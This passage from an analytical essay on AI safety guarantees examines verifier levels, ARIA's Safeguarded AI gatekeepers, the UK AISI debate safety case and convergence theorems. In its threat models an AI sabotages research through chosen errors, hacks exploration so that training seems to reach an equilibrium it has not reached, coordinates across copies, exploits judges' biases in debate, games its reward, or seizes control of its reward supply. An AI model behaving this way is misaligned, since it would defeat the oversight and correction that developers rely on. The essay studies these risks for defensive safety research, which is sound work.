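| 7 | The same, starting where problems seem most likely | Asymptotic |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time | Concrete |
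| 9 | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero | Concrete |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | Concrete |

Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system accepts a proof, a bound on probability, an asymptotic guarantee "or other comparable assurance". However, they also write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A system can therefore satisfy the definition with a kind of guarantee that they don't consider strong. (The guarantees that the UK AI Security Institute hopes to get from training AI systems by debate are also asymptotic.)

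Level 6 can be weak because a verifier qualifies if it would eventually cover every prompt, however long that takes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A verifier that had tested 10^18 of them every second since the big bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35.

An appendix to the framework allows a verifier that never stops but produces more and more accurate estimates. Each estimate is a range of possible values for ψ(π, m), and presumably each range should lie inside the one before. The printed condition reverses this, so the ranges can only grow. A verifier could meet the intended requirement by outputting "between 0 and 1" for its first 10^100 steps and improving only afterwards. The altered encryption scheme that leaves messages unencrypted until keys reach a million bits uses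 the same loophole.

The higher levels give explicit numbers, which can be vacuous. A level 8 verifier that tested prompts one at a time would correctly report that it had covered almost none of the possible prompts. At level 9, "the probability of failure is at most 1" is a sound bound. The levels describe only the form of a guarantee, so whether it is strong enough depends only on the permissible range.

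### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Two members of that group, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), had already gone further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can be sure of controlling. They write that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and the hardware would run nothing else. Secure devices called provable contracts would check that an action complies with a specification before a drone could fly or a DNA synthesiser could operate.

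Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated. A sufficiently powerful AI might find a way to do so, and a malicious one would use it.

For a finite machine whose workings we know completely, either a proof of safety or a violation exists, because one could in principle check every state. But a device with 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the length of the proof. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody could ever write down the proof. It can also have a flaw that nobody could ever find, a possibility cryptographers routinely rely on.

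Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. No system based on passwords or keys can literally guarantee this, because an intruder might guess them. Anyone could prove at most a concrete bound that depends on a hardness assumption, and the same is true of provable contracts that check cryptographic signatures. A superintelligent AI would be unusually well suited to finding the next attack like the one on HAWK.

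Tegmark and Omohundro recommend cryptography's models of adversaries as an example. They also list proving that the probability of bad outcomes is below specified limits among the problems researchers still need to solve. This goal is more modest than proving bad outcomes impossible, and it seems more achievable. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs. A regulator adopting this proposal would have to decide what the bounds should measure.

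### What a bound has to cover

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set out to produce such bounds. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA would put £59 million into the programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job is to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. People would deploy a system only with a proof that

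for every starting condition C in I, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p%,

where I is a set of plausible starting conditions, possibly infinite, and a trajectory is the whole course of events that follows. An ordinary evaluation estimates a similar probability, but only for a finite list of prompts.

The thesis leaves p open, but in an example it sets a limit of 10^(−4) on the probability that an AI controller harms at least one person who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. How safe this is depends on how long a trajectory lasts, which the formula doesn't specify. If a trajectory lasts a day, one controller could harm someone about once every 27 years on average, and a thousand controllers about once every ten days. If it lasts an hour, a single controller could do so about every 14 months.

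The formula also treats an accident that injures one person the same as one that kills a million. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which would distinguish the two by giving the yearly frequency of accidents of different sizes.

Comparing the AI with doing nothing can also hide harm. If nobody balances an electricity grid, it fails, and people get hurt in the blackout. A careless AI controller that caused the same blackout would harm nobody who would otherwise have been safe, so the example specification would not count the injuries. The designers would need a different baseline, such as the performance of the current human operators.

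The Next Web described the guarantee as applying to a particular action, which would make it much weaker. Suppose each action causes harm with probability at most 10^(−6), and all copies of a system together take 10^9 actions a day. The bound then permits 10^(−6) × 10^9 = 1,000 harmful actions a day on average. This average is the same whether or not the failures are independent, although if they share a cause, they may all happen at once. Stricter targets need much smaller bounds:

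| Harmful actions permitted, on average | Bound needed per action |
|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 10^(−6) |
| 1 a day | 10^(−9) |
| 1 a year | about 2.7 × 10^(−12) |
| 1 in 1,000 years | about 2.7 × 10^(−15) |

Testing could not establish the last of these. To be 95% confident that a system fails at most once in N trials on average, testers need about 3N trials without a failure, so in this case they would have to watch the system for some 3,000 years. That is a good reason to want a proof, provided its assumptions are at least as reliable as the number it produces.

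### When the world model is wrong

A certificate describes what happens in the world model. If p is the certified bound on harm, and δ is the probability that real events depart from the model, then

real probability of harm ≤ p + δ.

This has the same form as the bound for the CBC-MAC, with δ in place of the term for trust in the cipher. If p is 10^(−12) and δ is 10^(−3), their sum is about 10^(−3), so making p much smaller than δ barely reduces the total.

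Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. With ε = 10^(−5), the guaranteed probability of a safe day is only about 42%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 1.2 × 10^(−7). Establishing this by testing would require comparing the model with reality for about 300 days without finding an error, and assuming that conditions would stay the same.

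The verifier cannot supply ε, because its only information about the world comes from the model. A safety guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about world-model error, much as a cryptographic guarantee depends on an unproved hardness assumption, but there is less reason to trust the assumption about the model. Cryptographers everywhere study AES, whereas each power grid or hospital would need its own model, which far fewer people would test. A hardness assumption may be exactly true, but a world model always leaves something out, and its designers have to decide which omissions are harmless.

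Developers can reduce the risk that errors in the model invalidate the certificate by making the model cautious, so that it allows for more events than can really happen. The certificate then holds even if the model is wrong about which of these events are likely. Under the framework's definition, the model should be cautious in this way where feasible. Testing a model thoroughly may also be a better use of effort than testing each AI system, since developers can verify many systems against the same model.

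Monitoring helps too. In one design Dalrymple describes, the verifier checks before every action that a backup controller would still be very likely to return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Designers can then certify a simple backup instead of proving that a complicated controller always chooses well. However, the check depends on a model's prediction of whether the backup will work, and an error in that prediction can cause both controllers to fail.

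### Can anyone model the world and specify harm?

Critics of these proposals doubt that anyone can build adequate world models outside narrow settings. Physics, chemistry and biology don't provide a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could prove things about real situations. Even with such rules, proving a strong guarantee would require sufficiently accurate measurements of the starting conditions.

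*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes two further doubts from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He thought a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspected that the only AGI people could design and prove safe would be a fictitious one that, like a galactic algorithm, needs an infeasible amount of computation.

On the point about physics, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems, and a specification can require a system to stay where the known theories work. This seems convincing, and revisions to physics are probably a verifier's smallest problem. Computation is a more serious one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that deriving a world model from physical laws would be immensely complex,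 and suggest building it in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as a continuous substance instead of tracking its molecules.

Proponents also have two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which appropriately weakens the guarantee. The second is that every other approach to AI safety also makes assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. The second reply is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be low enough to be useful.

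They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI needs to understand only the parts of the world that a harmful plan depends on to carry it out, but a verifier needs an upper bound on the harm from everything it approves, including harm that nobody intended.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every one. The set is hard to choose, because a sufficiently cautious one may leave the AI unable to do anything useful. For example, no car moving at normal speed will pass if the set includes pedestrians who may jump in front of it at any moment, but if the set excludes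 them, the certificate does not cover such accidents.

The other main objection is that specifications are incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may then satisfy the measure while still causing harm. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

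Proponents reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what an AI should do, and that AI systems could help people find mistakes in proposed specifications. They add that many valuable properties are much easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro make this argument about cybersecurity, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

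These examples support narrow guarantees better than general ones. A synthesiser can reject known pathogens using a list of them, but rejecting every dangerous sequence requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. Success with the list would be useful, but it would be little evidence that anyone could specify safety for an AGI.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a more limited criticism. He likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio, and expect partial successes to be useful even if their most ambitious proposals fail. He and they may therefore disagree less about what to fund than the title of his talk suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim of an "only path" is harder to reconcile with his support for a portfolio.

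### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's original plan had three technical areas. The first was to develop languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. The second was to train AI systems to build the models, control machines and find the proofs, in ways that a verifier could certify. The third was to apply the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. Dalrymple preferred applications that scientists already understood in principle and that were not too sensitive to starting conditions, which avoided some of the modelling problems.

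The plan also had a political goal. Dalrymple hoped to show that gatekeepers could make it safe to use superhuman AI within 15 years, while providing more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. The countries and companies developing AI might then agree, under some assumptions about their incentives, to use their most advanced systems only with quantitative guarantees.

By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway, and thought he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. According to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation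 for this work.

Nora Ammann later took over as programme director, and ARIA made Dalrymple a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. Faster AI progress led ARIA to move the £18 million into verification tools, which it wants to make more ambitious and deliver sooner. An international agreement to use gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

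The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. Earlier verified software also held up against expert attackers, though the proofs took people a lot of effort to write. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested starting with a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they once sent over dedicated wires.

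ARIA states two reasons for its new focus, and neither is that the critics were right about world models. But the new focus avoids some of the difficulty, because a program's behaviour depends mainly on its code and the computer running it, and engineers can describe both far more precisely than a city or an economy. These descriptions can still leave out details that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

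Ammann still aims more broadly to express guarantees about harm. Her example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This is the same kind of bound as in 2024, but without a figure such as 10^(−4). She also suggests that for subjects such as epidemics and the climate, where the causes are uncertain, verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong, so this check alone would not limit the probability of harm.

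Ammann expects that, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme is developing better ways for people to examine them. She also points out that anyone who receives a certificate from another organisation needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they will use.

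## What would it take to turn the debate theorems into numbers?

A verifier of the kind ARIA wanted needs a mathematical model of everything an AI system might affect. The UK AI Security Institute hopes to avoid needing such a model by proving something about how developers train a system, instead of about its effects on the world. The institute's main example is debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018.

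### Debate as a training method

Developers often train AI systems by having people reward good answers, but this stops working when people can't tell which answers are good. In debate, a second AI looks for flaws in the first one's answer. Suppose the first AI writes a large change to a program. The second claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first traces the function step by step, and the second objects that a library the function uses behaves differently in the installed version. A human judge then only has to look up one fact. The winner gets a reward, and over many debates honest answers should earn the most reward.

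In the mathematical version, Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, the debaters pick one, and Alice splits that one again. After d rounds, the judge decides a single small question. The full tree of arguments has q^d such questions, so debate could save a great deal of work.

UK AISI's 2025 research agenda lists the resources that its asymptotic guarantees depend on, such as the quality of human data, training time and the capacity of the neural network. According to the agenda, experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence of safety, while full formal verification may be too hard. In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI calls the asymptotic approach a "middle ground". Under a suitable theorem, the debaters are honest at equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and experiments have to show that training has reached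 an equilibrium.

### Four claims and their missing values

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how such a theorem could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. In their example, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside a sealed datacentre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The developer has to show that the agent can't sabotage the research, using four claims:

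| Claim | Quantities without a value |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium | How close, and how much training it takes |
| Close to equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | ε′, and how often human judges make systematic errors |
| Retraining every k steps keeps the error rate below ε during use | ε and k |
| A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The number of actions n, and the number of bad ones, Z, that sabotage requires |

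The letters stand for results that nobody has yet. Buhl and colleagues call the details of their sketch hypothetical, and warn that the training time in the first claim may have "bad constants or exponents". The second claim is the one a theorem about debate could support.

### Obfuscated arguments

Early versions of debate had a serious weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes, like an RSA modulus. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the smaller numbers into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying somewhere, but he can't find out where without factoring the number, so he has to guess and Alice usually wins.

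This is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it. An honest debater then needs far more computing power than a dishonest one, so training may reward dishonesty.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. Their main theorem contained an error, which three new co-authors found and repaired. The corrected theorem is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

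In the new protocol, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks he is wrong and says whether his number is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward is proportional to his error. In the 600-digit example, Bob can give each interval a probability of about 1/q of containing a factor. Alice can't tell which interval contains one, so she will probably pick an interval where he is off by only about 1/q and earn almost nothing.

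### The theorem

The theorem makes four assumptions, where ε is a small fraction that the developer chooses.

1. Every question has a decomposition into q subclaims at each of d levels. A fixed rule gives the answer to a claim from the correct answers to its subclaims, and the judge answers the smallest questions correctly.
2. On all but a fraction ε of questions, an honest Alice can answer the question and every subclaim.
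3. On all but a fraction ε of questions, the decomposition is stable. This means that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most x, the resulting probability for the main claim is off by at most s·x. (The paper writes ρ for the stability parameter s.)
4. Training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds. Neither could gain as much as ε/s^(d+1) in average reward by doing something else.

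Bob must also be able to use strategies of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²), with η = ε/s^(d+1),

where n is the length of the question in bits. Size means the number of gates in a circuit, and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. Under these conditions, Alice answers fewer than 5ε of the questions wrongly.

In the proof, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least (1 − 2ε)/s^(d+1), because the second and third assumptions each fail on at most a fraction ε of questions. If Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, Bob can limit her average reward to (1 − γ)/s^(d+1) + η. At an approximate equilibrium, the second bound can't be much lower than the first, so γ is at most the sum of 2ε from the failed assumptions, ε from η, and less than 2ε from the equilibrium being approximate.

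The theorem doesn't specify how much computation Alice needs. It assumes she can answer the subclaims, and it measures Bob's work relative to hers. If her argument doesn't meet the stability condition, Bob can still defeat her when she lies, but she may also lose when she is right.

Stability depends on how a claim follows from its evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and two-thirds of them do. Then s is about 4, since many papers would have to be wrong to change the result. If a claim is true only when all q of its subclaims are true, as in a mathematical proof, s equals q. Any computation of T steps can be split in half repeatedly, but both halves have to be correct, so s is 2 and d is log₂ T. Since s^d is then T, debate saves no work over checking every step.

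### Putting values into the bound

The 5ε and the honest reward of 1/s^(d+1) are explicit. For Bob's size the paper gives only an order of growth, with an unknown hidden constant. Suppose that constant is 1, there are five rounds, the question is 1,000 bits long and ε is 1%, so that the theorem promises fewer than 5% wrong answers. Suppose also that every claim depends on a majority of its subclaims:

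| Subclaims q | True subclaims | s | Questions in the complete tree | Size of Bob's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | about 2^8 | about 2^46 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | about 2^16 | about 2^77 |
| 99 | 66 | about 4 | about 2^33 | about 2^356 |

In every row, going through the whole tree would take far less work than the bound allows. With 99 subclaims, the bound falls below the size of the tree only at a depth of 132, where the tree has about 2^875 questions. With nine subclaims, it never does, because both numbers grow at least ninefold with each round. If Bob needs as much computation as the bound allows, prover-estimator debate is a galactic algorithm at sizes like these.

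Bob may need a much smaller strategy than the bound allows. The factor 2^(3q) is so large because, in the proof, Bob writes down a probability for every possible combination of answers to the q subclaims, and a trained model might need only a few good estimates. The bound gives a strategy size that is sure to be enough, but nobody has shown that smaller strategies fail.

The 2025 version of the theorem also set the number of subclaims at O(c·(8/ε)^c) for a question whose answer has a proof that can be checked in n^c steps. If c = 2, ε = 10% and the hidden constant is 1, that is 12,800 subclaims, which would make Bob's strategy even larger.

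The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy. It builds the strategy through a series of corrections, each of which requires knowing the right answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run". The fast attack on the elliptic curve P-256 likewise exists, but nobody can construct it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob.

Training would also have to be precise. With s = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, the debaters must come within 0.01/4^6, or about 2.4 millionths, of their best possible average reward. If rewards varied by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring an average that accurately would take about 1.7 billion debates.

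### A debate with explicit numbers

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of these difficulties. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob wins immediately if her argument's stability parameter exceeds an agreed limit s. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure.

Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers support her, when at most half do. She must be lying about at least one-sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the ones she counts as support, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one she lied about. If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could decide whether she has a majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

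Over d rounds, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/s^d, with no hidden constant. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements needed by any protocol that can only put questions to human judges and can't examine how they think. If every step of an argument has a stability parameter of at least s, such a protocol needs at least 0.98·s^d human judgements to be right 99% of the time.

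| s | Rounds | Chance that one debate catches a wrong answer | Debates needed for 99% | Fewest judgements for any such protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 35 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/64 | 293 | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/1,024 | 4,714 | 1,004 |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 in a million | about 4.8 million | about 1 million |

A developer could use this table. For the 99 papers and five rounds, 4,714 judgements replace a tree of 9.5 billion. That is still a lot for one answer, and the last column shows that a better protocol of the same kind could reduce it by at most a factor of five. Training may need fewer debates per question, because Alice never loses when she is honest and so always has a reason to be. But if she loses only one debate in 1,024 when she lies, those losses may take a long time to affect her training.

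The guarantee also applies to every individual question, whereas the prover-estimator theorem applies only to an average over many questions. The guarantee still requires an honest Alice to find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims. And it treats the human judge as infallible, so a dishonest Alice could build an argument whose false subclaims are ones people tend to believe.

### Do real models learn to play the game?

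Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Their debaters were small by current standards, with between one and eight billion parameters, and argued about long reading passages, with larger models as judges. Bob's probabilities did not reliably improve. Alice's behaviour hardly changed, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

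Guan and Hou think the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because the rewards that make honesty best in theory did not give the models a signal they could learn from. They may be right, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the largest model trained for only 120 iterations and the debates were short. Alice barely changed, so the debaters probably never came near an equilibrium. The result counts against the first claim of the safety case, at least for small models, but does not test the theorem.

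Other recent experiments with simpler forms of debate are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker language model as a fixed judge and reports that debate made the trained model less likely to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reaches a favourable conclusion.

The choice of judge seems to matter, though. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped people, while its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from a significant improvement in accuracy to a decline. This complicates the safety case, which replaces the human judge with an AI because people could not decide so many debates themselves.

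It is also hard to know how far these results will carry over to more capable systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that researchers imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker model, and that both may differ from the real gap. Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, worries that on questions that are hard to check, models will become more convincing faster than they become more accurate. Accuracy scores from today's models would not show whether this will happen, so they can't be used directly as ε′.

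### The deployment bound

Even a well-trained system may behave differently once people use it for new tasks. The third claim relies on continued training to correct this, and on a bound from Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is that

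total loss compared with an aligned system ≤ c·ρ·k·√T,

where c is a hidden constant. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

If k is 100 and T is 1,000,000, the bound is c·ρ·100,000. But if the loss from each decision is at most ρ, the total loss from a million decisions is at most ρ·1,000,000, whatever the system does. The bound improves on that limit only if c is below 10, and Christiano gives no value for c. In general, the bound is vacuous unless T is larger than c²k². With k at 100, it is vacuous for the first 10,000 decisions if c is 1, and for the first 100 million if c is 100.

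Even with c = 1, the system could make 100,000 of the million decisions as badly as possible. This is acceptable only if 100,000 times ρ is a small part of what is at stake, which is what Christiano means by low stakes. The approach isn't meant for systems that could cause a catastrophe with a few decisions.

The proof of the bound also covers only convex training problems, in which following the slope downhill always leads towards the best solution. Training a neural network is not convex. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks but does not prove it, and also assumes that the training objective is perfect.

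Debate would leave an error rate of ε′ in the objective, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term in a footnote, which makes the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T). If ε′ is 1%, k is 100 and the hidden constants are 1, the second term exceeds the first after 100 million decisions. From then on, the permitted loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, and its average per decision never falls below 1% of the worst case.

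### Random failures and chosen ones

An error rate of 1% over 10,000 answers means 100 wrong answers. If they are scattered at random, most will probably be harmless. Suppose sabotaging a research result takes five particular wrong answers. The chance that random errors hit all five is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But a system that could choose its errors could sabotage 20 results and still be right 99% of the time.

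According to the Institute's agenda, learning theory usually treats the failures as random, but the worst case for safety is an advanced AI that controls them strategically. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The fourth claim then requires n·ε to be smaller than Z. With n = 10,000 and Z = 5, the error rate ε would have to be below 0.05%, not 1%.

These numbers depend on what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. If an answer consists of 100 steps and each step counts as an action, n is 1,000,000, and the same error rate permits 100 times as many errors. Buhl and colleagues would reset the datacentre after each paper so that errors can't build up from one to the next, but they admit that copies of the same system might coordinate anyway.

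A bound on total loss has the same weakness. A forum comment, *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible*, describes a system whose losses so far are 1,000 below the proven limit. That system could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound, so a good record doesn't guarantee that the next answer is right.

The protocol by Li and colleagues offers a partial solution, because the randomness comes from Bob instead of from the AI's mistakes. If the developer runs 4,714 separate debates on each of the five crucial answers, every wrong answer has at most a 1% chance of going undetected, even if Alice has chosen it carefully. The chance that all five go undetected is again at most one in ten billion. These bounds depend on the judge, however, and if Alice has found a false statement that people reliably believe, none of the debates will expose it.

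### What the Institute says is missing

Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can currently support a strong argument that a system is safe, and UK AISI says in its agenda that it is far from having safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees. According to UK AISI, such a case would need exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input, in addition to debate itself. Even with all of these, the argument would cover only low-stakes uses.

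The new theorems have made the most progress on obfuscated arguments, but only for questions with stable arguments. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter in AI research have them. The sketch leaves the space for evidence about stability blank. The Institute suggests making small changes to a debate's inputs and measuring how much the outcome changes, which could at least give an estimate of s.

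The developer needs a limit on systematic errors in human input, but Buhl and colleagues say it is unclear what level would be low enough. Shared biases don't average out during training, as random mistakes should. UK AISI lists as an open problem the design of a protocol in which Bob can block questions that exploit these biases.

The largest gap is probably the lack of exploration guarantees. A model might engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Training could then appear to have reached an equilibrium when it hasn't. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether her reward falls. That would measure how far Bob was from his best response, which would have to be less than 2.4 millionths in the example with 99 papers. But if her reward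 didn't fall, that would show only that this round of training had found no better strategy, which would also happen if Bob were deliberately avoiding the best ones.

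## How soon do convergence theorems about learning systems take effect?

The debate theorems describe what happens at an equilibrium but not how long training takes to reach one. Similarly, many theorems about learning systems show that a system's predictions or behaviour converge, meaning they get arbitrarily close to some ideal if the system keeps learning, but not how long this takes. For one well-known method, no program can calculate that time in general.

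### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an idealised way to predict any sequence of symbols. In its simplest form, the predictor considers every computer program that might be generating the sequence and gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. It drops each program whose output conflicts with the symbols so far, then gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that output it.

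Suppose some program really does generate the sequence, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest one that does. Theorists call K the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. If M_t is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that actually came at step t, then according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011),

(1 − M_1) + (1 − M_2) + (1 − M_3) + … ≤ K · ln 2 ≈ 0.69·K.

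The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the terms must shrink towards zero. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, the predictor guesses wrong only when it gives the right symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. Each wrong guess therefore adds at least 1/2 to the sum, so the predictor can make at most about 1.4·K of them. That limit is about 11,000 wrong guesses in total for a sequence from a thousand-byte program, and about 11 billion for one from a billion-byte program. Solomonoff later proved a similar result for sequences that contain randomness. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that the complexity of the true probability distribution limits the total squared error in the predicted probabilities.

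Few convergence theorems are this explicit, but no program can calculate K in general. Anyone who has a program that generates the data can use its length as an upper limit on K, but would have little need for a predictor. K also depends on the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that changing the language changes the error bound only by a constant, and that the predictor succeeds asymptotically even with a terrible choice of language. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and for a terrible choice it could be a trillion bits.

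The bound also limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. For example, a short program can generate 2^100 ones followed by zeros forever, so the predictor makes few mistakes in total on that sequence. But after 2^100 ones, it predicts another one with near certainty and gets the first zero wrong. The small total is little help to someone who depends on that prediction. The predictor is also uncomputable, so no one can run it.

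### Logical induction

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power, so it can compute what every program will output. A real reasoner is also uncertain about things it could work out in principle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm for this kind of uncertainty. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process supplies proofs.

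Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a market price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. An algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount. To meet this condition, their algorithm combines all such strategies into one large trader. On day n, it searches for prices at which this trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars.

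The condition implies, among other things, that the inductor's probabilities converge and are logically consistent in the limit. It also implies that if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the inductor gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7, once n is large. But Garrabrant and colleagues write that these properties hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit", and they call the algorithm impractical.

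The condition rules out only unlimited profits, which no trader can make in a finite number of days. An inductor would therefore still satisfy it if its probabilities for the first 10^100 days were nonsense, which is the same loophole as in the altered encryption scheme.

A cleverer proof could not supply a general deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable statement and every ε, a day after which the statement's probability stays above 1 − ε. Anyone could then find out whether a given statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and a missed deadline. If the statement is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its probability converges to something below 1, so it eventually misses a deadline. But logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for every statement, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

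This argument does not rule out deadlines for particular statements or for narrower classes of statements. A developer would need a separate theorem for the class they cared about.

### An agent that becomes unambitious

Unlike a predictor, which only produces probabilities, a reinforcement learning agent chooses actions and learns which ones earn reward. A sufficiently capable agent might find that it can earn the most by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, BoMAI, that should eventually have no reason to do this.

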